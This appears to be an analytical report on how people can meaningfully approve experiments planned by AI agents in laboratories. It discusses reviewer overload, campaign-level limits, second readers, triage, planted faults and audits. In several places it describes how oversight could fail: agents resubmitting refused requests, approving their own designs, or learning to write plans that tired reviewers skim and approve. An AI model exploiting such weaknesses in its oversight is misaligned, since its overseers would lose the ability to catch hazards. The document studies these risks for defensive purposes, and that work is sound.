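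A single signature for the whole campaign takes by far the least reviewer time. Half an hour would be far too little for six months of work, but even a full week would be only a seventh of the hours needed for approving each plate. However, the reviewer has no experiments to read in advance, because GPT-5 designed each round from the results of the last. He can approve only limits, such as the permitted ingredients and the largest volumes. Biosafety committees already work in roughly this way when they approve a project and its containment, though their caseloads are largely unknown.

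Limits protect people only if they stay fixed or if someone reviews each change to them. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 new ingredients, and Ginkgo's staff added those they could buy. After the third round, the staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract, and for the fourth they gave GPT-5 internet access. By then, an approval signed on the first day would no longer have matched the campaign, much as the 2012 authorisation at the Torrance refinery did not match the 2015 job.

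### Toronto: one approval, twenty measurements

The Toronto team wanted to know which of six oxidant systems best turned the simple compound p-toluidine into an orange-type dye. The agent proposed 24 combinations of oxidant and dose, plus four controls. The team went over the design with experimental chemists and prepared the 28 wells by hand. The agent then had to choose which wells to measure, and in what order, on an instrument that separates a mixture and weighs its molecules. Each measurement, called an injection, normally uses 0.2 microlitres of sample.

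The agent could send requests to the instrument only through software that checked them, and a researcher controlled two permissions. One was a switch that allowed the agent to act at all. The other was a card listing the wells, objective, measuring method and maximum number of injections, with buttons marked "Approve" and "Deny". After the researcher approved the card, nobody signed off on individual measurements.

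The campaign used 20 injections. The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It found that potassium permanganate produced far more of the dye than the other oxidants, and an independent analysis of the same data gave the same result. It also flagged two wells where sample transfer had probably failed, and organic chemists confirmed its reading of the data.

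The software refused or deferred 12 requests out of the agent's 465 tool calls:

- three to measure a well already in the queue;
- three that repeated an identical call;
- two to start a campaign that already existed;
- two made while another session was using the instrument;
- one made when the queue was full;
- one made before the researcher had switched on the agent's permission to act.

All twelve refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so the software turned nothing down during the long stretch without a researcher. That is good evidence that the agent could keep to its limits, but those hours did not test the checks. The checks control which requests reach the instrument and do not judge whether an experiment is hazardous, so Liu and colleagues call them operational rather than chemical. They suggest adding a chemical hazard assessment before anyone approves a campaign's limits.

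About 20 minutes after approving the card, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record outside the approval procedure. Liu and colleagues report this as a flaw in their design.

The change did no harm, and the campaign stopped at 20 injections, which the original limit would have allowed. The researcher was also entitled to want it. But no step in the process gave anyone a chance to ask whether 30 was a sensible limit. That matters because the limit affects how an agent works, as well as when it has to stop. Liu and colleagues later replayed the recorded data to the same agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, with different limits. Under tight limits, it typically measured the best well at about the seventh injection. With a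 limit of 28, enough for every well, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well at the 21st. They ran the test with the 28-injection limit only once.

The limit on the card also didn't cover 12 of the 32 injections, because they fell outside the campaign's count. Before the researcher approved the card, the agent had made 11 single injections under the general switch, and the team had run one blank.

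The single approval spared someone from being available each time the instrument finished. Overload does not explain the team's choice, since a researcher could have read 20 requests at five minutes each in less than two hours. The risk was also small, because the agent could only choose among wells that people had already filled. Liu and colleagues also want an agent to choose the next reaction, which a person or approved machinery would then prepare. An approval written for measurements would not suit that work well.

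The researcher who wanted the results also approved the limits and raised them. At the invented plant, the engineer who wanted the bigger pump had to convince a safety engineer who did not need it. The Toronto procedure gives the researcher control over the agent but does not require anyone else to review the researcher's decisions.

The team never tested the emergency stop during the campaign, and it was designed to block new requests but let an injection in progress finish. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Reviewing work up to August 2026, they conclude that self-driving laboratories have shown they can operate within set bounds, but not that they are reliable when left alone.

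### Letting the agent decide what is feasible

In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, Hur and Lee (2026) would give an AI agent a decision that Toronto kept with people. In today's automated laboratories, they write, a person still decides whether a proposed design is feasible, useful and informative. They argue that in a laboratory run by an agent this decision "must be made by the agent itself". Their agent would use published knowledge and past results to propose designs and discard the infeasible ones before anything runs.

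Their July 2026 paper is a plan with no experimental results. They intend to compare the agent with human-guided design and three automatic methods, measuring how many trials each needs and how often it proposes something infeasible. They do not propose to count hazardous designs, but a feasible design can still be unsafe, like the larger pump in the invented plant.

Hur and Lee's approach is strongest where feasibility means fitting the equipment, because software can check that better than a tired person can. They include a separate feasibility check instead of relying on the language model alone. The weakness is the lack of independence, since an agent that wrongly treats two chemicals as compatible may propose mixing them and then approve its own design. If two agents make the same mistakes, adding the second helps less than adding a second person with different training. Zhu and Cai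 list such correlated failures among the drawbacks of using several agents.

### Why review could be worse than in a plant

A reviewer can spot poor checking from a badly filled-in form. The engineer who wrote "none, same solvent, same pipe" had plainly not thought about the relief valve, and blank boxes show auditors where nobody looked. An AI agent can fill in every box and give a reason for every choice, as GPT-5 did in its laboratory notebook, so its forms may lack these warning signs.

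A reviewer may learn little about an experiment from a good written justification. When the second AI model scored GPT-5's designs along with their justifications, the best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. That scoring concerned cost and yield rather than danger, but a human reviewer who relies on the written justification could go wrong in the same way. Hur and Lee also cite research from 2025 in which agents often picked the same experiments even after researchers had scrambled the results the agents were supposed to learn from, so an explanation that refers to the data does not prove that the data affected the choice.

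Reviewers also lose colleagues when agents plan the experiments. A safety engineer can question the person who wrote a request, notice a hesitation and walk out to the equipment with them. An agent answers immediately at any hour, which is an improvement on chasing the signatories of a green folder, but its answer may repeat an error in the request. At Brookhaven, the lead agent checked a setting for the smallest distance between measurements and confirmed it. The scientist then saw on a plot that the measurements still sat on the old, coarser grid, and another agent found the fault in the code. Experiments of this kind used to need three experts, so two people who might have noticed the problem were no longer involved.

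The agents also caught the scientist using the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. In the three sessions, 18%, 8% and 18% of corrections were cases where the scientist caught someone else's mistake. These are shares of the errors that someone found, so they cannot show what fraction of all errors the scientist caught.

Software repeats its mistakes. A technician who misreads a volume usually spoils one well or one row, while GPT-5's conversion error ruined a whole plate. The plate's 312 wells of 20 microlitres held about 6 millilitres in total, too little to do much damage in most cases. The same error in a process that uses litres could do much more. But repetition also makes a fault easier to find, because a reviewer who properly checks any one well has checked them all.

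Finally, an agent can resubmit a refused request almost for free. The Toronto agent's instructions told it to treat a refusal as information to correct from, and the software had to block three identical repeated calls. Suppose a reviewer catches a harmful design 80% of the time and judges it afresh each time he sees it. If the agent submits it five times without fixing the fault, the chance that he approves it at least once is

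1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

Reviewers who remember the earlier refusal will do much better than this, but remembering is harder when the queue holds hundreds of similar designs or several reviewers share it.

### Why review could be better

Many AI-planned experiments are repetitive and carry little risk. The Ginkgo mixtures contained no living cells and mostly differed in the amounts of familiar ingredients. A reviewer who sees the same kind of plate every day can learn what a normal one looks like, and English breast screeners kept finding the same share of cancers over 200 consecutive cases. Repetition helps only if the requests really are alike, because a reviewer working from habit would likely miss a new ingredient in the 300th plate.

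Software can also check the plans. In the invented plant, the safety engineer had to dig out an old calculation to compare the relief valve with the new pump. If a structured plan includes both capacities, software can compare them every time. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing all experiments this way, so that software can check them against safety rules and the current state of the equipment before they run. The team applied the idea to a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan and ran a real experiment with it. One experiment can show that the approach works, but not how often the checks would stop a dangerous plan.

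Such checks stop only the errors that someone anticipated and wrote down. In simulated trials by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the agent could correct errors that the software reported, but two of 65 protocols were still wrong at the first attempt. One of them started mixing colours without first fetching a beaker. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that checking physical experiments still depends heavily on human experts, and that many steps cannot be undone once a reagent is used up or a well is contaminated.

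Complete logs would supply evidence that was missing from nearly every case in plants and committees. For example, nobody could establish how many changes each Williams manager was handling in 2001. The Toronto system kept every request, refusal and result, and a laboratory could also record when each reviewer opened a design and what they decided. Luthra and colleagues used their transcripts to reconstruct who proposed, decided and corrected what. An AI model did much of the sorting, and a human annotator agreed with 62 to 86% of the reconstructed chains in the samples they checked, so even a complete log needs careful reading.

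Instruments can also enforce limits no matter who approved the experiment. The Toronto device accepts only approved measuring methods and holds at most 20 runs in its queue. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system limited to approved procedures and fitted with interlocks, which physically prevent unsafe operation, may be more trustworthy than a seemingly harmless agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

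These advantages are strongest for hazards that can be expressed as a number or a list. A limit on volume, temperature or permitted ingredients works as well on the ten-thousandth run as on the first, but it does not prevent a reaction between two permitted ingredients that nobody thought to forbid. The laboratory depends on a person to notice that kind of hazard, and the older evidence is least encouraging on this point.

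### Five predictions

No published study appears to have measured the catch rate of people who approve AI-planned physical experiments. The predictions below therefore rest on evidence from other kinds of review, and the percentages are judgements of how likely each one is to be right.

1. Where one reviewer has to sign more than 1,000 AI-planned experiments a month one at a time, the median review will last less than a minute. Cigna's doctors averaged 1.2 seconds, and the boards at Johns Hopkins voted on studies in blocks. Programmers facing a stream of prompts often gave blanket permission instead. The confidence is about 85%. Logs showing longer reviews at most laboratories that work this way would refute it.

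2. A single reviewer approving individual designs in a steady stream will stop fewer than half of the serious hazards that someone deliberately plants among them. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the planted command, even early in a session. Laboratory reviewers have more training and more at stake than those testers, and radiologists still found most of the rare cancers, so the confidence is only about 65%. A trial at working volume in which reviewers stopped at least 60 of 100 planted hazards would be strong evidence against it.

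3. Most serious faults that get past the software checks will affect a whole plate or more. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the two spoiled plates at Ginkgo and the fact that agents generate many wells with the same code. Ginkgo's team could also have overlooked faults in single wells, which are harder to see. Confidence is about 60%, and incident records from several laboratories in which most faults were confined to single wells would show that the prediction was wrong.

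4. In at least one campaign in ten, someone will change the approved limits outside the approval procedure, unless the software prevents it. This happened in the Toronto campaign within half an hour of approval. At Irving Oil's refinery temporary changes outlived their approvals, and at Texas City nine trailers followed the first without any review. The pressure is an ordinary one, because the person running the work learns something and wants to adjust. Confidence is about 80%. An audit of 100 campaigns that found fewer than five such changes would refute it.

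5. For repetitive work with familiar ingredients, reviewers who spend their hours on a campaign's limits will stop at least as many hazards as reviewers who spend the same hours signing for each run. The main support is the arithmetic, since 290 hours allow a thorough study of the ingredients and how they might react, or 29 seconds for each mixture. The readiness of Claude Code's users to reject plans is weaker support. Confidence is about 60%. A trial could test the prediction by planting the same hazards in both arrangements and giving both groups equal time, and it would fail if the people signing for each run stopped more. The prediction does not extend to new ingredients, larger volumes or live organisms, where the limits themselves would be guesses.

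## Which measures keep approval meaningful as volume rises?

The plants and review boards described so far published little about whether their remedies worked. Better evidence comes from medical screening and airport security, where people search for rare faults all day and someone can check what they missed. None of this evidence is about laboratories run by AI agents, so each measure needs some adapting.

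### Limiting how much one person reviews

In the United States, a cytotechnologist, who examines cell samples under a microscope for signs of cancer, may look at no more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where she works. Roberson (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee, quotes the rule, which sets 100 as an "absolute maximum" and bars laboratories from using it as a performance target. Each laboratory must also set a personal limit for every cytotechnologist, based on checks of her accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months.

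Screening 100 slides in an eight-hour day leaves 4.8 minutes for each. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research in which screeners' time fell from 5 minutes a slide to 3.7, or about 130 slides a day. The share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. This is good evidence for having a limit, though it doesn't show that 100 is the right one. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed 80 gynecologic slides a day, examined over at least eight hours. Without the minimum hours, someone could rush through 80 slides in three hours and stay within the limit.

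Software has complicated the counting. Screeners may examine up to 200 slides a day if they use an imaging system that picks out the parts of each slide to look at. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, looking only at those parts counts as half a slide, and going on to examine the whole slide brings the count to one and a half. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told the same advisory committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient". Enforcing a limit also depends on records. Inspectors found that one laboratory had no proper procedure for recording its screeners' slides and hours, so nobody could have checked whether they kept to the limit.

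A limit delays work, and there seem to be no published figures for how much. Of the cases described earlier, the Toronto instrument came closest to having a stop rule. It refused requests when its queue was full, but this protected the machine's time, not the researcher's. If a laboratory applied the same rule to a reviewer who read 12 plans a day, it might close the queue at 36 so that no accepted plan would wait more than three working days. Once the queue was full, the AI system would have to stop submitting plans until the reviewer caught up. At Ginkgo, reading the designs for the last round would have taken a full-time reviewer about eight working days.

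Managers would notice idle robots much sooner than they would notice careless reviews, and could then hire another reviewer or plan fewer experiments. They could also raise the limit, or let urgent work skip the queue. Staff at Irving Oil's refinery misused the emergency label, so the laboratory would need to count how often people skip the queue.

### Adding a second reader

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's decisions. The first reader called back 2,928 women for further tests, 616 of whom had cancer. The second reader called back another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reader thus found 13% more cancers but also sent 530 more women without cancer for tests, about 6.5 for each extra cancer.

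The same data show that the two readers' mistakes were far from independent. The women had 866 cancers, including those that came to light before the next screening two years later, and the first reader found 71% of them. If the readers' mistakes were unrelated, the second reader should have found about 71% of the 250 that the first reader missed, or 178. The second reader found 82, or 33%. Some of the 250 were probably too small for anyone to see at the time, which exaggerates the shortfall, but trained people looking separately for the same thing do seem to miss many of the same cases.

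The second reader's expertise also matters. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, eight radiologists worked in pairs, and double reading raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two of the eight were breast specialists, and they found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

Researchers disagree about whether double reading is worth the money. Radiologists accounted for less than 10% of the €66 that each Dutch examination cost. If half of the radiologists' share paid for the second reading, each extra cancer cost less than about €4,000 to find, not counting the cost of testing healthy women. Coolen and colleagues favour double reading on these results, but they could not tell whether the first reader would have been more careful without a second. Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) analysed data from 28,636 women in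 *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*. Coolen and colleagues report that Posso's team found no significant rise in detection and concluded that double reading was not cost-effective. The programme Posso's team studied was smaller and settled disagreements by arbitration, which may explain the difference.

For a laboratory, this favours a second reviewer with different training, such as a process safety engineer alongside a chemist, who decides before seeing the first opinion. In the Dutch programme either reader could call a woman back without the other's agreement, and a laboratory could let either reviewer stop a run. The group meetings that Williams adopted are better for asking questions, but everyone hears the first opinion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody should oversee work whose approval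 benefits them. The researcher in Toronto did this. Reading every plate a second time at Ginkgo would have raised the total from 290 hours to 580.

### Sorting requests by risk

US law already provides one form of triage for plants by exempting replacements in kind from review. In *How Management of Change Prevents Major Process Safety Incidents*, Gurary says that staff sometimes apply this label to parts that differ from the originals in material, operating range, vendor or design standard. She writes for a company that sells change-management software and names no accident, but BP managers also misapplied the label when they defended the new blowdown drum at Texas City.

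The "replacement in kind" category can also widen gradually without anyone making an obvious mistake. In the invented plant, the original pump delivers 10 cubic metres an hour and the relief valve can pass 12. Years later that model is no longer sold, so a technician fits one that delivers 11 and calls it a replacement in kind. The next replacement delivers 12.1, which is more than the valve can pass. Each pump nearly matches the one before, and no safety engineer has reviewed either change. Comparing each new pump with the original design specification would have prevented this.

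Gurary warns that plants that review every change the same way create bottlenecks, which encourage people to work around the procedure. Triage shortens the queue, but it also gives people a reason to describe a change as minor. She suggests asking supervisors and engineers what criteria they use to decide whether a change needs review and, if their answers differ, fixing that first.

The best evidence that triage can work comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned the women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI software highlighted suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. With the software, radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and they found 29%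 more cancers, with no increase in false positives, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 per 1,000 women had cancers that appeared between screenings with the software, compared with 1.76 without. The trial established that the new system was no worse on that measure, but not that it was better.

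At least one radiologist read every scan in this trial, including the lowest-risk ones. The developers had built and tested the software on more than 200,000 scans. No laboratory has a comparable collection of hazardous and harmless experiment plans, so a laboratory would have to rely on written rules for triage. It could not assume that those rules sort plans about twice as well as chance, the level at which triage started to beat skimming under the curve assumed earlier.

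Sensible rules would send a plan to full review if it includes a new ingredient, a larger volume, a higher temperature, a living organism or a pair of ingredients that nobody has mixed before. Volume and temperature limits should be based on the originally approved values so that they can't creep up as the pumps did. The AI system that proposes a plan should not choose its review category, just as the engineer who wants the larger pump should not choose the category for that change.

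### Asking for fewer, larger decisions

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should finish a logical unit of work and present all of its changes together, so the reviewer can judge related actions at once. They base this on research on attention and do not test it. The other support is also indirect. For example, Claude Code's users readily reject plans, and the Toronto campaign ran safely on one approval but involved little danger.

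Reviewers can easily miss a dangerous detail in a large request, as happened at Williams with a single form for six heat exchangers. A reviewer with half an hour for a plate of 78 mixtures has 23 seconds for each, and may assume the whole plate is familiar.

Software could help by showing reviewers only the mixtures that fall outside limits someone has already examined. If 75 of the 78 mixtures stay within those limits, the reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of the other three. This works only if the limits are safe in combination as well as one at a time, so reviewing the limits at the start needs much more time than reviewing any later plate.

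A reviewer who gives a broad approval also assumes that the agent will follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A laboratory can automatically compare each instruction sent to the robots with the approved plan and stop when they differ. The approval should list the changes that would end it, such as a new ingredient or a larger total volume, so that the agent has to ask again if it changes the plan.

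### Planting known faults

Many airports measure screeners' catch rates every day with a system called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images have been altered, and she learns immediately whether she found the threat. Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

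Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats inserted into X-ray images. They would probably find a smaller share of real threats. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags. The scores still help to compare screeners, since those who do better on inserted threats also do better on a certification test.

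*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a much worse result, a report of baggage screeners missing as many as 95% of threats. That figure and the 88% come from different settings, so the gap between them does not measure how much inserted images inflate screeners' scores. It is still a reason not to treat a good score as proof of safety.

Planted targets can also sharpen attention. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for rare letters among similar ones and found 68.0% of them. With planted targets and feedback, they found 75.6% of the real ones. Spreading the planted targets through the session worked as well as putting them in one block. The benefit was limited to the kinds of target planted, so a laboratory that planted only wrong volumes should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing incompatible chemicals.

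Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared planted targets with double reading at equal workload. In the planted version, one person instead of two viewed each test image, and readers used the time saved to view extra images that always contained a target. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the two experiments gave no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers.

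This result is disappointing for breast screening, because every false alarm sends a healthy woman for tests. But a laboratory might welcome a reviewer who becomes quicker to object, even if his judgement is no better, when a needless question takes up a few hours and a missed hazard could injure someone.

The planted plans should look like the agent's own mistakes. Staff could take a real plan, introduce one fault, such as a wrong unit conversion or an untested pair of ingredients, and block the robots from running the plan. Adding 29 to Ginkgo's 580 plates would have taken the reviewer about 15 more hours. If he stopped 23 of the 29, his true catch rate would probably be between about 60% and 90%. He would also see a fault about once every 20 plates, compared with about once every 240 for the real flaws at Ginkgo.

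### Checking approvals afterwards

Cytology laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the slides their screeners have called normal. They choose some at random and others from patients at higher risk, and federal guidance advises against telling screeners in advance which slides will be re-examined. The results help set each screener's slide limit, so those who miss too many abnormal slides get fewer to read. A laboratory running AI-planned experiments could likewise re-examine a sample of approvals and lower the daily limit for reviewers whose approvals turn out to be wrong.

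Gurary proposes a quicker check for plants, in which managers pick five to ten changes from the past year and see whether the records are complete. A sample that small will usually reveal a very common problem, but if a fifth of all files have gaps, ten chosen at random would show none about 11% of the time, and five would show none about a third of the time. Serious faults are rarer, and if 2% of approvals are bad, an auditor has to review about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The auditor also has to examine the decision behind each approval, because the records can be complete even when someone has misjudged a relief valve.

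Audits come too late to stop the runs they sample, so they suit low-risk work best. Hazardous work needs a second review before the run starts.

Long runs of approvals by one person are easy to monitor but also easy to misread. An alarm set at 59 approvals in a row would go off by chance about twice in 1,000 requests for a careful reviewer who rejects 5% of them, even though he has less than a one in twenty chance of approving any particular 59 in a row. An alarm at 150 would rarely go off for him. If only one request in 240 is faulty, though, even a perfect reviewer has a better than one in three chance of approving 240 in a row. Planting faulty requests in the queue solves this problem. If one request in 20 is a plant, a reviewer who approves 150 in a row has probably missed seven or eight.

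Mitchell and colleagues list other warning signs, such as review times that stay the same while plans become more complex, or a reviewer who stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. They suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted fault could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure. They offer no trial showing that any of these signs predicts a missed hazard.

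### Letting software screen first

Software can do part of a reviewer's job. In a British trial, women had their mammograms read by two radiologists, by one radiologist with software that marked suspicious areas, or by both methods. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* reports that two readers found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women, and one reader with the software found 7.02. Using the software saved a radiologist's time, but 3.9% of women were called back instead of 3.4%, or about five more per 1,000.

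Those radiologists still looked at every scan. If a laboratory saves time by not reading the cases that software clears, it can't learn how many abnormal ones the software misses. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists*, software called 29,625 cervical slides normal, nearly 70% of those it analysed. Cytologists judged 1.72% of these, or about 510, to be abnormal, all in milder categories. The researchers knew this only because people had also examined the slides.

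People therefore need to keep reading a random sample of what the software clears, and someone other than the author of its rules should do it. Each fault they find can become a new rule. The people who read the rest should look for things the software cannot judge, such as whether two permitted ingredients might react. Anthropic's testers judged the same commands as its classifier and would have added almost nothing to the 89% it stopped.

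The table compares the measures. The evidence is strongest for the first three, though most of it comes from searches of medical images.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit per reviewer | Slide screeners missed more when their time per slide fell by a quarter | Delay, or more staff | People treat the limit as a target, or send urgent work round it |
| Second reader | 13% more cancers found in 99,013 mammograms | Twice the reading hours, more false alarms | Both readers miss the same faults |
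| Triage | Randomised trial with 44% less reading and no rise in missed cancers | Writing and checking the sorting rules | Requests in the wrong category, or categories that drift |
| Fewer, larger approvals | Argument and indirect comparisons | Longer first review | A dangerous detail goes unnoticed in a large request |
| Planted faults | Laboratory experiments and routine use at airports | Time spent on fake requests, more false alarms | Unrealistic faults, and no help with kinds that nobody plants |
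| Audits and run-length alarms | Required for medical slides, but effect on accuracy not established | A second reading of each sampled case | The audit finds the fault after the run |
| Software screening | Trials in mammography | Building and updating the checks | Nobody reads what the software clears |

### Should a person sign for every hazardous run?

The argument for requiring a signature on every hazardous run is that a reviewer may catch faults nobody thought to write into a software check. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list every failure of an AI agent beforehand, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. A laboratory explosion is also irreversible, while a delay rarely hurts anyone, so review may be worth the time even if it stops only a minority of hazards. Requiring a signature also makes the crew wait, which the night crew in Baltimore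 had no reason to do, and identifies someone with the authority to refuse.

The case against requiring a signature is that it can make everyone else less careful. The 2011 hazard study at Williams relied on the word "complete" in a tracking system, and managers who believe a person checks each run may see less need to pay for a better interlock. Mitchell and colleagues, who want stronger human oversight, describe two ways an approval could become worse than useless. First, people who mostly watch an automated system lose the skill to judge it, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Second, if developers train agents on reviewers' approvals, tired reviewers will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the agents may learn to write them. The second effect is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues cite no case of it.

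The two sides can be compared with one inequality. Let c be the reviewer's catch rate, and let k be the factor by which hazardous requests increase because other people relax. The signature does more harm than good if

k × (1 − c) > 1, or k > 1 ÷ (1 − c).

A reviewer who stops 13.6% of hazards, as Anthropic's testers did, makes things worse if the other safeguards let through just 16% more hazardous requests because a reviewer is there. A reviewer who stops 86% would still be useful if those safeguards let through seven times as many. Nobody seems to have measured how large this increase is, but a laboratory can estimate the share of hazards a reviewer stops by planting faults. Approval is therefore hard to justify when that share is low and much easier to justify when it is high.

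Reviewers need time to achieve a high catch rate, which limits how many runs a laboratory can treat as hazardous. At two hours per review, twenty hazardous runs a month would take 40 hours, or a quarter of one person's time, while a thousand would take more than twelve people. A laboratory that promises a signature on every hazardous run will therefore be under pressure to classify fewer runs as hazardous, so the choice of who classifies them will matter as much as the choice of who signs.
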